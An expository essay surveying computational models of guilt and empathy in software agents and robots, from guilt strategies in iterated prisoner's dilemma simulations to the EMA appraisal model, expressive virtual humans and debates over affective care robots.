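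## Guilt as a strategy in repeated games between software agents

Arkin and Ulam gave guilt to a single robot under human command. The computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and The Anh Han and their colleagues have studied how guilt fares among software agents that interact repeatedly, when only some of them have it. In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) borrowed the guilt level and threshold from Arkin and Ulam's robot. An agent that reaches the threshold in their model loses some of its payoff, rather than its weapons, and may then start to treat its partner better.

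When these researchers write that an agent feels guilty, they mean that it pays this cost. They describe such emotions as strategies in a game, "sans specific embodiment nor subjective quale", meaning without a specific body or any felt experience.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose two programs owned by different firms swap weather data every day. Cooperating means sending good data, which takes some effort, and defecting means sending junk. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

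A program scores more by defecting whatever its partner does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both programs defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

In the iterated version, the same two players meet for many rounds, and each player's move can affect what the other does later. Cooperation can therefore develop, but it isn't guaranteed.

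### An illustration with a guilt cost of 3

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the studies. Suppose that one of the programs has to pay 3 points of guilt every time it defects. Its payoffs are then:

| The agent's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect without guilt | 5 | 1 |
| Defect with guilt | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

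With guilt, cooperation is the better choice in both columns, so two guilty agents will cooperate and get 3 points each per round. This roughly matches the biologist Robert Trivers's speculation that guilt evolved because it makes defection less attractive.

A guilty agent loses to a guiltless one. The guiltless agent defects and gets 5 points each round, while the guilty agent gets 0 because, once its guilt is counted, it still does better by cooperating. After ten rounds the score is 50 to 0. If agents copy whichever strategy earns more, guilt will soon disappear.

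The remedy is to make guilt depend on the partner. The agent could lose the 3 points for defecting only if its partner cooperates, or defects but also shows guilt. Once it has identified its partner as a guiltless defector, it can defect without this penalty. Both then get 1 point per round, and the guiltless agent can no longer exploit the other. With a partner that also shows guilt, the agent still cooperates and gets 3 points.

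### Strategies that spread by imitation

The agents in the published models don't do this arithmetic themselves. Each has a fixed strategy, and the payoffs determine which strategies spread. An agent A compares its payoff *f*<sub>A</sub> with the payoff *f*<sub>B</sub> of another agent, B, and copies B's strategy with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*f*<sub>B</sub> − *f*<sub>A</sub>)</sup>).

If the two have done equally well, the chance is 50%. If B is 2 points ahead, it is about 88%, and if B is 2 points behind, it is about 12%, so agents sometimes copy a worse strategy. Agents also occasionally switch to a random strategy. The researchers use these rules to calculate the share of time the population spends with each strategy.

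In the 2017 model, an agent's guilt level starts at zero and rises by one with each defection. When the level reaches the agent's threshold, the agent can pay a guilt cost, *γ*, to lower it by one. Most of the analysis uses two extremes: agents that never reach their threshold and agents that have to pay after a single defection. Some guilty agents pay and keep defecting, while others defect once, pay, and then cooperate.

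Pereira and colleagues first let agents feel guilt whatever their partners did. Guiltless defectors took over the population at every guilt cost, and no cooperation emerged. The researchers then changed the rule so that an agent paid only if its partner cooperated or showed guilt as well. Under this rule, reformers can beat both kinds of persistent defector if

(*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*)/2 < *γ* < (*Ω* − 1)(*R* − *P*).

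*T*, *R*, *P* and *S* are the four payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0 in the illustration), and *Ω* is the number of rounds. Here, strategy A "beats" strategy B if a lone A player is more likely to take over a population of B players than a lone B player is to take over a population of A players.

The left-hand side is the average gain from defecting. In the illustration, an agent gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, so the average is 1.5. If the guilt penalty is smaller than that, an agent scores higher by continuing to defect and taking the penalty than by reforming. The right-hand side is what two reformed agents gain by cooperating for the rest of the game. In a ten-round game, they get 3 points instead of 1 in nine of the rounds, a gain of 18. If the penalty is larger than that, an agent does better by never taking it. The illustration's penalty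 of 3 is well within this range.

With the payoffs that Pereira and colleagues used, the range of guilt penalties for ten rounds ran from 1 to 9, but reformers were the most common strategy only when the penalty was between about 1 and 1.5. Agents that cooperate from the start never incur the penalty, so they can spread among the reformers, and guiltless defectors then exploit them. Doubling the benefit of cooperation kept reformers the most common strategy up to a penalty of about 5.

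A higher guilt threshold did not help much either. It lets agents defect several times before they are penalized, so reformers take longer to start cooperating with each other. The best threshold for cooperation was the lowest one at which reformers did about as well as they could.

### Social and non-social guilt

In the 2017 model, an agent lost no payoff by checking whether its partner was guilty. In the preprint *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023), checking reduced the agent's payoff. The Journal of the Royal Society Interface published a later version, *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025), in July 2025.

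In this model, guilt is social if it depends on the partner and non-social if it follows from the agent's own act alone. The model subtracts an additional social cost from a social agent's payoff for cognitive empathy, the effort of working out what its partner feels.

The study compares six strategies. The letters in each strategy's label describe the agent's behaviour in order, so DGCS stands for an agent that defects (D), feels guilt (G), switches to cooperation (C), and is social (S).

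| Label | First round | When it pays for guilt | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Cooperates | Never | Cooperates |
| D | Defects | Never | Defects |
| DGDN | Defects | After defecting, whatever the partner does | Defects |
| DGCN | Defects | After defecting, whatever the partner does | Cooperates |
| DGDS | Defects | After defecting, if the partner cooperates or shows guilt | Defects |
| DGCS | Defects | After defecting, if the partner cooperates or shows guilt | Cooperates if it has paid, otherwise defects |

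All the guilty strategies begin with a deliberate defection. Cimpeanu and colleagues left out guilty agents that cooperate from the start because the model has no accidental defections, so these agents would never feel guilty and would behave exactly like C. Much of the psychology the researchers cite is about people who avoid doing wrong because they expect to feel guilty, but no agent in the model defects less because it anticipates guilt.

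When everyone plays with everyone, the strategies chase each other in a circle. DGCN beats DGCS whenever the social cost is above zero, because it doesn't pay to watch its partners. Guiltless defectors then exploit DGCN. And DGCS beats the guiltless defectors, provided that guilt and watching are both cheap enough. For a ten-round game in which cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives its partner 2, the condition is

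*γ* + 11*γ*<sub>s</sub> < 9,

where *γ*<sub>s</sub> is the social cost. This cost counts eleven times because a DGCS agent pays it once when it meets another of its kind, but in all ten rounds when it meets a guiltless defector. If guilt costs 1 point, watching has to cost less than about 0.73. Social guilt is therefore much more vulnerable to expensive watching than to expensive guilt.

### Why it matters who meets whom

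Cimpeanu and colleagues ran the six strategies in three kinds of population. They set the cost of cooperating at 1 point and the benefit at 2 or 4 points, and varied the guilt cost and the social cost.

In the well-mixed population, all 100 agents could meet each other. DGCS spread when the social cost was small, and did best when guilt cost about as much as cooperating. Non-social guilt did not spread at any of the costs.

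On a square lattice, each of 900 agents played only with its four neighbours. At a benefit of 2 and a social cost of 0 or 0.1, DGCS dominated for guilt costs from about 1 to 8, a far wider range than in the well-mixed population. Some non-social guilt also survived at intermediate guilt costs.

The third population was a scale-free network of 1,000 agents with four links each on average. In such a network, most agents have few links and a handful of hubs have very many. At a benefit of 4, it produced more cooperation than the grid, and non-social guilt became common across the whole range of costs.

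Non-social guilt can survive in networks because cooperating agents form clusters. An agent in the middle of a cluster interacts only with other cooperators, so guiltless defectors can't exploit it, and it doesn't need to use resources to monitor its partners. Defectors can still exploit agents at the edge of the cluster.

But clusters protect cooperators even without guilt. On the grid with a benefit of 4, plain C was the most common strategy over a wide range of costs, and DGCS overtook it only when the cost of guilt was high. Comparing the same network with and without the guilty strategies would show how much guilt contributes. Cimpeanu and colleagues plotted this kind of baseline for some of their scale-free results, but their main comparison is between networks and the well-mixed population, which shows the network's effect on guilt and cooperation together.

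None of this explains where guilt comes from. In the network simulations, each agent starts with one of the six strategies at random, so about two-thirds of them start with some form of guilt. In the well-mixed calculations, an agent that switches at random can acquire a complete guilty strategy in one step. In *Guilt for Non-Humans*, Pereira, Han and colleagues had likewise stated their hypothesis for populations that already had guilt. They separately suggested that guilt arose when people came to believe that gods and animal spirits knew of harmful deeds no human had seen, but the models don't test this idea.

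An engineer can install guilt directly, so she might not care how it originated. But if she controls all the agents, she can install unconditional cooperation instead and avoid the payoff lost to guilt. Guilt is useful to her only if other people's agents can join, as in an online market, and if their owners will copy whatever strategy is profitable.

### Visible guilt and faked guilt

The economist Robert Frank gave the best-known argument that guilt can benefit the person who has it. In his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, he argued that moral emotions make commitments credible. Suppose a shopkeeper needs someone to mind the till and would never notice if small sums went missing. A selfish applicant can promise not to steal, but the shopkeeper has no reason to believe him. An applicant who would feel terrible about stealing will keep her promise, but she gets the job only if the shopkeeper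 can tell that she would feel this way, perhaps from how she blushes and fidgets over a small lie. Her guilt then stops her from taking the money but earns her a wage that the selfish applicant can't get.

Social guilt works in a similar way, since DGCS agents cooperate with partners that show guilt and don't let guiltless ones exploit them. Selfish agents therefore have a reason to learn to fake guilt if they can.

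*When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) models agents that play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and sometimes defect by accident. An agent using the strategy called grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for ever, so a single accident permanently ends cooperation. "Guilt-prone" agents follow grim trigger, but they apologise after defecting by accident and forgive partners who apologise. "Fakers" always defect and always apologise, and some of their apologies are accepted.

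Rosenstock and O’Connor give two defences against those who fake guilt. Guilt can be hard to fake, or an apology can require the apologiser to give something up. Human guilt seems only somewhat hard to fake because, unlike some emotions, it has no stereotyped facial expression or posture.

Making agents lose points when they apologise can deter fakers even if sincere agents lose just as many. The model's payoffs show this, if further accidents are ignored. Two agents stuck in mutual defection each get 1 point a round. With ten rounds left, a guilt-prone agent that apologises and is then able to cooperate gets 2 points a round, a total gain of 10. A faker uses its partner's forgiveness to defect once more, which gets it 3 points instead of 1, a gain of 2, and then has to apologise again. If an agent loses 5 points per apology, only the guilt-prone agent gains by apologising.

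Guilty apology was more likely to evolve when relationships were long, when guilt was hard to fake, and when apologizing did not lower an agent's payoff too much. Even then, a population of unconditional defectors was also stable in this model, so a few guilt-prone newcomers could not take it over.

Pereira, in *Software sans Emotions but with Ethical Discernment*, reported a similar result from his work with Han and others. In those models, an apology is a payment to the partner, and agents can agree to cooperate before the game starts. Apologies increased cooperation only if they were "sincere", meaning the payment was large enough. Below a certain threshold, agents that repeatedly accepted agreements, defected and apologised took over the population. Cooperation was then lower than if agents had taken revenge for broken agreements.

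These results make me-too guilt look unprofitable, but they depend on agents actually losing payoff when they show guilt. The DGDS agent is a sort of faker, since it takes this loss without reforming, and a high enough guilt cost keeps it in check. The model has no agent that shows guilt without the loss, and social agents never misread their partners. Frank's argument relies on people having limited control over their blushes, but a program displays whatever its owner has coded, and a language-model agent can write a remorseful message with almost no effort. An open system of software agents would need some way to verify that a guilty agent had taken the loss, such as a deposit that a third party holds and the agent can lose.

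### Ethical software without emotions

Pereira thinks that software can have ethical discernment without emotions. He argues from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role, such as what causes it and what behaviour it produces, and not by what it is made of. Just as the same program can run on very different computers, a state that functions as guilt doesn't need any particular kind of body. He therefore treats "emotions" in software as strategies or rules of thumb.

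His evidence comes from simulations in which agents often cooperate more, and do better as a group, when they can recognise each other's intentions, make commitments, apologise, forgive and, in some conditions, take revenge. Separately, he and Ari Saptawijaya used logic programs to model judgments about whether an action is permissible, partly by reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Neither the simulations nor the logic programs represent a felt emotion.

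The simulations are weak evidence of ethical discernment, because cooperation between the players can be bad for everyone else. Suppose the two players are pricing programs for rival petrol stations. Cooperating means keeping prices high, and defecting means undercutting. Two DGCS programs would undercut each other once, take the guilt penalty, and overcharge drivers from then on. Nothing in the model would count against this, because "wrong" just means defection and only the players have payoffs. The logic programs are a better candidate for discernment, since they at least represent the question of whether an act is permissible.

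Pereira's functionalism is also in some tension with the claim that his software lacks emotions. If a strategy does everything that guilt does, a functionalist should say that the software has guilt. If it does only part of that, the simulations can't show that the missing part is unnecessary for ethics. He probably means that the software lacks felt or embodied emotions. A rationalist about moral judgment could accept that position. A neosentimentalist could too if the software could judge when guilt was fitting, but these agents only follow a rule about when to take a penalty.

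### Guilt or a self-imposed penalty?

The guilt cost in these models looks a lot like the pound that some people put in a jar whenever they swear. They may do so because they feel guilty, but the pound is a penalty, and someone who felt no guilt could use the same jar.

Rosenstock and O'Connor treat their guilt-prone agent as a behavioural strategy, not a representation of anyone's emotion. They infer that if a type of behaviour is beneficial, and guilt causes that behaviour in people, then evolution will tend to favour guilt in people. They also point out that an organism can behave altruistically without guilt. Their inference works because people already have the emotion. It gives no reason to think that a software agent that behaves the same way has guilt, because the programmer wrote the behaviour directly.

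In people, guilt is also supposed to explain why the wrongdoer changes. In the models, the guilt penalty and the change in behaviour are separate parts of the strategy. DGCN and DGDN agents lose the same amount of payoff for the same act, but only DGCN agents then cooperate. If the programmer removed only the penalty from DGCN, the agent would still reform and would have a higher payoff.

Giving up payoff is useful for DGCS because other social agents respond to it. Rosenstock and O'Connor compare their guilt-prone strategy to a secret handshake by which agents recognise whom to trust, and the comparison also fits DGCS. This resembles the way human guilt reassures other people, but any recognisable signal that lowers the sender's payoff could do the same job.

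The guilt penalty also does nothing for the injured party. Pereira and colleagues assume that an apology honestly signals guilt but doesn't benefit the partner, and in the later study the agents only punish themselves. An agent that sent junk data in the first round never sends the good data afterwards to make up for it. The apology models, in which the offender compensates the partner, come closer to repair. The size of the guilt penalty doesn't depend on the harm either. In the illustration, an agent's defection lowers a cooperating partner's score by 3 points and a defecting partner's by 4, but a non-social agent would receive the same penalty for both.

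Social guilt is more sensitive to circumstances, and Pereira and colleagues defend it as common sense. They say that it makes sense to feel guilty about harming someone only if you perceive that they aren't trying to harm you too, as in war. They have a point when an agent stops sending good data to a partner who only sends junk, since it is hardly wronging that partner. But DGCS defects in the first round, before it knows anything about its partner. If the partner turns out to be a guiltless defector, the agent incurs no guilt penalty, although it was just as willing to cheat an honest one. A thief isn't innocent just because the wallet he stole turns out to belong to another thief. The models switch guilt off in such cases because the other agent could otherwise exploit it. That is a good reason for a designer to leave guilt out, but it doesn't show that guilt would be unfitting.

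The fact that this guilt spreads only when it raises an agent's payoff doesn't show that it isn't real. Human guilt may have evolved for the same reason, and people can still feel it out of regard for those they hurt. Whether an agent's guilt is real depends on how the agent itself works. Pereira suggested that a future agent could adjust its own guilt by reasoning, roughly, that it would have fared better if it had felt guilty earlier. Such an agent would be considering its own payoff when it decided how guilty to feel. If it felt only as much guilt as improved that payoff, it would be very close to Haidt's perfectly selfish creature, who cooperates only when she expects a net gain.

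## Agents that compute emotions by appraising events

The guilty agents in Pereira and Han's games have no information about how much a defection hurt the other player. An appraisal model starts from that kind of information. Appraisal theorists in psychology hold that emotions follow from appraisals, which are evaluations of how an event affects goals, what caused it and whether it conforms to norms. A program that keeps track of goals and causes can compute emotions in a similar way, so that the same bad outcome produces guilt, anger or sadness depending on who caused it.

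EMA, short for "Emotion and Adaptation", is one of the best-documented programs of this kind. Marsella and Gratch (2009) presented it in *EMA* as a model of how human emotions unfold from moment to moment. They also built it into larger systems that perceive, plan, talk and gesture.

### What EMA computes

EMA keeps a record of what has happened, what is true now and what may happen next. The record lists actions, their preconditions and effects, and who performed or intends each one. It also contains the probabilities of future events, along with utilities, which are numbers for how much an agent wants or wants to avoid a state of affairs. The record can include other people's utilities as well as the agent's own.

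For each state in the record that matters to someone, EMA works out several appraisal variables:

- *Desirability* is how far the state helps or hinders what an agent wants. EMA can compute it from the agent's own perspective or from another's.
- *Likelihood* is the probability of the state. For the past and present it is always 0 or 1, because EMA assumes that the agent can observe these fully.
- *Causal attribution* is who deserves the credit or blame. This depends on who performed the action, but can also depend on whether they intended the effect, foresaw it or acted under coercion.
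- *Controllability* is whether the agent itself could still change the outcome.
- *Changeability* is whether someone else could.

Simple rules then attach emotion labels to patterns of these variables. Four of the labels matter here:

| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fear | The state is undesirable for the agent and not certain |
| Sadness | The state is undesirable for the agent and certain |
| Anger | The state is undesirable for the agent, someone else caused it, and controllability is not low |
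| Guilt | The state is undesirable for someone else, and the agent caused it |

The guilt rule accounts for blame only through causal attribution, because EMA has no variable for whether an act broke a norm. The rule also sets no condition on likelihood, so taken literally it applies even to harm that the agent is only planning. This would give EMA the anticipated guilt that the agents in the repeated games lack.

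The guilt rule doesn't require the agent to mind the harm, either. It can still assign the label "guilt" to a robot that gives no weight to a patient's pain, as long as the robot has recorded that the patient minds. This is a problem for anyone who thinks guilt has to come from concern.

The best-known alternative is the OCC scheme, which Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published in 1988. OCC separates reactions to events, which people judge by their goals, from reactions to actions, which they judge by standards. If an agent disapproves of its own act for breaking a standard, the result is shame, which OCC defines broadly enough to include guilt. If the agent is also displeased by the outcome, the two reactions combine into remorse. Disapproval of someone else's act and displeasure at the outcome combine into anger. EMA's original rules came from OCC, but Marsella and Gratch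 revised them after evaluation studies and made anger depend on controllability.

### A late painkiller

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz describes a robot that looks after a largely immobile person at home. One morning the patient is in terrible pain and asks for medicine. The robot has to consult a remote supervisor before it gives her any, but the wireless connection is down. Scheutz asks whether the robot should break the rule.

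Suppose that it waits, and the patient gets her painkiller two hours late. Suppose also that its designers have given it a preference for keeping her pain low. The emotion then depends on why the robot could not reach the supervisor. The EMA and OCC papers do not discuss this case, but their rules give the following results:

| Why the medicine was late | EMA | OCC |
|---|---|---|
| The robot unplugged the router to charge itself | Guilt | Remorse |
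| The supervisor had switched off her phone during her shift | Anger | Anger |
| A storm brought down the line | Sadness | Distress |
| The robot unplugged the router to run the patient's oxygen machine | Guilt | Distress |
| The robot unplugged the router to charge itself, but the patient slept through the delay | None | Shame |

Either scheme can give an event several labels, and the table shows the one most specific to the cause. The second row lists anger on the assumption that the robot can still do something, such as ring another supervisor. If it can't, EMA's label is sadness. EMA has no label for regret, so sadness is also its closest label for wishing the storm had not happened.

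The two schemes give different results in the last two rows. When the robot needs the socket for the oxygen machine, EMA returns guilt because the robot has still caused the patient pain. OCC doesn't return remorse, because the robot did nothing blameworthy. When the patient sleeps through the delay, EMA doesn't return guilt, because nothing bad happens to anyone. OCC still returns remorse if the robot has a standard against cutting off its supervisor, because it has broken that standard.

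OCC seems closer than EMA to guilt as most people understand it, since a guilty person sees her act as wrong and not just as the cause of something bad. But OCC needs someone to write the standards for judging acts. EMA doesn't need these standards, but without them it can't distinguish a justified harm from a careless one. D'Arms and Jacobson might accept this in some cases, because they think guilt can fit a justified betrayal, but it's hard to see the oxygen machine case as a betrayal.

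### Making amends or shifting the blame

After the appraisal, EMA picks a coping strategy, which changes either the situation or the agent's view of it. One strategy is making amends, in which the agent forms an intention to reverse the harm. EMA favors this strategy when the action is likely to succeed. The robot that unplugged the router would plug it back in, contact the supervisor and fetch the painkiller.

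The robot can't undo the two hours of pain, however. When an agent has little control over an outcome, EMA gives priority to other strategies. It can shift responsibility to anyone who helped cause the outcome, such as a supervisor who left no second number. The guilt rule then no longer applies. If the harm hasn't happened yet, EMA can also lower its estimate of the harm's likelihood, or lower the utility of the threatened goal so that the robot gives less weight to the patient's comfort.

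These strategies belong in a model of people because people use them, but they look like defects in a machine that is supposed to be moral. The robot would stop blaming itself because the blame was unwelcome rather than because it had learned anything new, like the man in the Cogs Project's example who blamed the pipes for his friend's flooded apartment. A designer could delete these strategies and keep the one for making amends, but the robot would then need another way to respond to harm it can't repair.

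In other respects, EMA improves on Arkin and Ulam's guilt variable. It ties guilt to a particular outcome, whereas the adaptor adds everything to one total. It also recomputes the appraisal whenever the record changes, so the label "guilt" disappears if a log shows that the connection had failed before the robot touched the router. Guilt in EMA can also lead to repair, which the armed robot never attempts.

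The model's mood calculation works against this precision. EMA adds up the intensities of all its current appraisals with the same label, converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, and calls the result a mood. It then adds the mood back to each appraisal with that label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot's guilt about the late painkiller has an intensity of 0.5, and its fear that the patient is about to fall has an intensity of 0.6. If other recent mistakes have raised its guilty mood to 0.8, while its fearful mood is 0.6, the totals are 1.3 for guilt and 1.2 for fear. The robot then deals with the painkiller first, even though its fear about the fall was originally more intense. People's moods probably do bias them like this, but a designer of care robots would want to leave this feature out too.

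### The pigeon and the umbrella

Marsella and Gratch tried the model on a real incident. While they were filming two actors for another study, a pigeon flew through the window. Within 2.6 seconds, one of the actors seemed to go from surprise to fear, raised her umbrella as if to hit the bird, and then showed concern for it.

EMA reproduced much of this. The noise at the window was unexpected, which produced surprise. An attack by the pigeon was undesirable, and the actor was too close to use the umbrella, which produced fear. Once she had backed away, she could hit the bird, so controllability rose and fear turned into anger.

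Then the simulated bird got caught in the other actor's hair. Its injury was undesirable and certain, and the agent could do something about it. EMA labelled the agent's emotion as anger, though the woman in the video appeared to feel something more like empathy. The simulated agent did go to help the bird. EMA has a rule for guilt but none for compassion. Marsella and Gratch acknowledged the mismatch and suggested adding rules for emotions directed at others, which would be easy to do.

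The incident is weak evidence for the model because Marsella and Gratch wrote the list of possible states, actions and preferences after watching the video, and set the timings to match it. They acknowledged this, and reported that earlier studies had found good agreement between EMA's predictions and people's responses in artificial situations. The bigger difficulty for a home robot is that a programmer has to think of the router, the oxygen machine and the second phone number in advance.

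### Blushing in the prisoner's dilemma

Gratch also worked on agents whose emotions appear only on their faces. In *Expression of Moral Emotions in Cooperating Agents*, de Melo, Zheng and Gratch asked 28 people to play the prisoner's dilemma against two virtual humans, 25 rounds with each. The payoffs were prison terms, and a player cooperated by staying silent or defected by testifying against the other player.

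Both virtual humans played the same random sequence of moves for five rounds, then copied whatever the player had done in the previous round. They differed only in their facial expressions, and one stayed neutral throughout. The other showed gratitude when it and the player had both cooperated, and remorse, with blushing cheeks, when it had betrayed a player who stayed silent. If the player betrayed it, it showed distress, reproach or anger, depending on how the previous rounds had gone.

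People cooperated in an average of 16.6 of the 25 rounds with the expressive agent and 12.9 with the neutral one. If the faces made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 1.4% of the time. Fifteen people preferred the expressive agent, nine preferred the neutral one and four had no preference. Participants rated the expressive agent as more human-like, with an average of 4.36 against 3.32 on a six-point scale. Its average rating for considering their welfare was also higher, at 3.96 against 3.25, but this difference was not statistically significant.

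The sample was small, with 28 people connected with one university, and the experiment can't show that remorse in particular made the difference. People may also be put off by a face that stays blank for 25 rounds. A later experiment helps address the blank-face problem because both of its agents showed emotion. De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch reported that people cooperated more with an agent that smiled after mutual cooperation than with one that smiled after exploiting them.

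de Melo, Khooshabeh and colleagues (2018), in *Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing*, compared software agents with avatars, figures that represent people. When the emotions suggested an intention to compete, participants cooperated just as little with the avatars as with the agents. The way the researchers described the dilemma also affected the participants' choices.

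### Remorse that changes nothing

The expressive agent's remorse had no effect on its moves. From the sixth round on, it betrayed a silent player only when that player had testified in the previous round. Every blush from then on was therefore for a deliberate act of retaliation that the agent would repeat the next time, which would seem insincere in a person.

Guilt in EMA helps decide what the agent does, whereas the agent in de Melo's experiment would play exactly the same way without its blush. Marsella and Gratch describe the label "guilt" as mainly a convenience, for example for choosing a facial expression, because the pattern of variables behind it selects the coping strategy. Without that pattern, the robot would have no reason to plug the router back in.

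A single system can have both kinds of emotion, or only one. Arkin and Ulam's variable changes what the robot can do and doesn't require a face. Ghafurian, Budnarain and Hoey (2019) tested an agent based on appraisal theory in a social dilemma with 117 participants. Participants rated it as more human-like than the baseline agents, and seeing an agent as human-like increased cooperation. The longer version of the study, *Improving Humanness of Virtual Agents and Users’ Cooperation through Emotions* (2019), used an emotional model similar in spirit to EMA. These results measure what people think of an agent and how they treat it. Testing whether the emotion affects the agent's own conduct requires removing the emotion and seeing whether the conduct changes.

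### A source of motivation

EMA appraises only states that matter to someone, and a state matters only because a programmer has given it a utility or linked it to something that has one. In *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents*, Gomila and Amengual (2012) argue that a fully autonomous moral agent needs a motivational component of its own.

Gomila and Amengual begin with two engineering problems. A designer may want to guarantee that a robot's behaviour will stay within what is permissible, and their example is Arkin's architecture for military robots. Or she may want a robot that can take part in moral interaction, which presumably includes blaming others, answering for its own acts and reconciling with them afterwards. They think only the second kind of robot would have full moral autonomy.

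The usual approach gives the robot a moral reasoning system that looks ahead, weighs possible actions and rules some out, much as a chess program does with moves. Critics of this approach doubt that anyone can write down principles that capture people's moral sense. They argue that moral interaction depends on appraisals, which in turn depend on an agent's orientation towards itself and on what motivates it. Without any motivation, a robot could register that a patient is in pain and that it caused the pain, but neither fact would count for or against anything, so the robot could not develop moral emotions.

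This seems right about appraisal. EMA, for example, would have no emotions if every utility were set to zero. It's less clear how much motivation the argument requires. If a number in a table is enough, then EMA already has what Gomila and Amengual want, and so does a thermostat if it is described elaborately enough. If it isn't enough, the natural further requirement is that events go well or badly for the robot itself. A programmer who enters −8 for the patient's pain gives the robot a reason, in some sense, to fetch the painkiller, but hardly makes the pain matter to the robot.

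Evolution and upbringing do much to shape people's basic motives, which people don't choose either, so the programmer's choice of the number is not the problem. Gomila and Amengual warn against drawing too simple an analogy between natural and artificial systems.

A rationalist would reject an earlier step in the argument. If Michael Smith is right that a rational agent is moved by its beliefs about what it should do, moral reasoning might supply the motivation without emotion. And many buyers would prefer a robot without full autonomy. Gomila and Amengual point out that there is a trade-off between predictability and autonomy, and a hospital that wants its patients to get their medicine on time has an obvious reason to choose predictability.

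### Scheutz's dilemma

Even a designer who only wants a predictable robot has to decide how it should respond to people's emotions. In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, Scheutz imagines an elderly woman whose robot helps her out of bed. If she shows pain and the robot carries on without showing sympathy, she may conclude that it doesn't care. Scheutz thinks robots that ignore emotion will hurt people, because people read a lack of expression as indifference. This is a moral reason to build robots with affect, his general term for emotions, moods and similar states.

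But there are also moral reasons not to build affective robots. If the robot only displays affect, its owner may become attached to a machine that can't return the attachment, leaving her open to exploitation. If the robot's affect is genuine, the robot may suffer. In either case, the robot may also cause distress by misjudging the interaction.

Scheutz concludes that genuine affect is the lesser evil because it would at least make two-way bonds possible. He accepts that this trades some possible suffering in machines for less suffering in people. His other reasons are that affect might help a robot make good-enough decisions when it has no time for better ones, and that sufficiently complex robots may develop states like guilt whether or not anyone designs them to. He does not claim that affect is necessary or sufficient for ethical decisions.

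This trade-off is hard to accept. A manufacturer could make a million robots that are able to suffer, just to spare their owners some loneliness. The owners might not get what they hoped for either, because a robot with feelings of its own might not like the person it works for. Scheutz's example of how such a robot could suffer is unrequited love, which might make the household unhappy too.

A more modest option is for the robot to detect that the woman is in pain, slow down, ask where it hurts and call a nurse, without claiming to feel anything. Scheutz expects that robots will ultimately need emotions of their own to respond well to emotion. But he also notes that a system can recognise emotional expressions without being emotional, which is most of what this robot needs to do.

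Leaving out the sympathetic face would not get rid of attachment, though. In his paper on moral competency, Scheutz describes a robot built only to help with physical chores, whose owner gradually becomes attached to it out of gratitude. The case is hypothetical but not far-fetched. If people become fond of whatever helps them every day, leaving out the face will only reduce the problem.

### Sympathy that people know to be artificial

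Most people don't ask for feelings when researchers ask them what they want from robots. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, Nääs, Thellman and Ziemke (2025) gave each of 271 people in Sweden a description of one of six robots. The participants then rated, on a slider from 0 to 100, how much they wanted the robot to have each of twelve abilities. Six concerned thinking and acting, such as reasoning logically and explaining decisions, and the other six concerned feelings, such as happiness, pain and love for specific people.

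The average for feelings was between 24.9 and 28.6 for five of the robots, including a surgical and a military one, and 41.6 for the companion robot. The average for thinking and acting was about 69 to 76 for every robot except the cleaning robot, which averaged 58.5. So even people imagining a robot friend mostly cared more about whether it could think and act than whether it could feel.

Eighty-four participants added usable comments, and 46 of these wanted a robot without feelings. Seven wanted a robot that had no feelings of its own but could understand people's feelings, which is close to the modest option for the woman getting out of bed. Another seven sympathised with the robot, and one compared owning an emotional robot to owning a slave.

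These results don't refute Scheutz, because about three-quarters of the participants were aged 18 to 25 and all of them were only imagining the robots. His claim is about how people react to a machine in front of them, which may differ from what they would tell a survey. For example, someone can sincerely want an unfeeling robot and still be hurt when it ignores her.

*The compassion illusion* (K. G. and Joseph, 2025) cites a more relevant study by Dorigoni and Giardino, in which people read emotionally supportive messages. When they learned that an AI had written a message, they rated it as less sincere and less morally credible than one from a person, even if the wording was identical.

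K. G. and Joseph think this supports their view that machines imitate compassion without having it. They worry that people will settle for the imitation, and that real friends, who get tired and say the wrong thing, will come to seem inadequate. They want such systems to make clear that they are artificial, and to occasionally suggest that the user talk to a friend or a counsellor.

Readers have a reason beyond prejudice against machines to give a message lower ratings when they learn that a program wrote it. On Strawson's account, people look for goodwill behind each other's words, and a kind message is much weaker evidence of goodwill when it comes from a program than when it comes from a friend.

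But people want more than sincerity from a kind message. K. G. and Joseph accept that chatbots can reduce loneliness and help where human therapists are scarce. The sincerity ratings don't measure comfort, and a person may find a message comforting while knowing that nobody meant it, just as people find comfort in songs written for no one in particular.

They also have little bearing on agents like EMA, because a reader who learns that an AI wrote a message learns nothing about what went on inside the system. In a more relevant experiment, two robots would give patients the same apology for a late painkiller. The researchers would tell the patients that one robot always apologises, while the other apologises only when it has determined that it was at fault and started to put things right.

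## Robots and agents designed for empathy

Empathy is a response to a patient's pain, whoever caused it, whereas a robot's apology for a late painkiller is a response to its own mistake. Engineers have tried to build empathy in two ways. Some machines infer what a person feels and then choose a caring response, which requires only cognitive empathy. Others are designed to have distress-like states of their own that another's distress can trigger. These states are meant to provide affective empathy, and supporters of this approach think a machine without it has no reason to care about what it infers.

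### Recognising distress and choosing a response

*Influence of agent's self-disclosure on human empathy* describes a social robot with cognitive empathy, by Mollahosseini and colleagues. A neural network recognises the person's facial expression, and the robot uses the result in its spoken dialogue. For example, if the network labels a face as sad, the robot could ask what is wrong without needing any state that resembles sadness.

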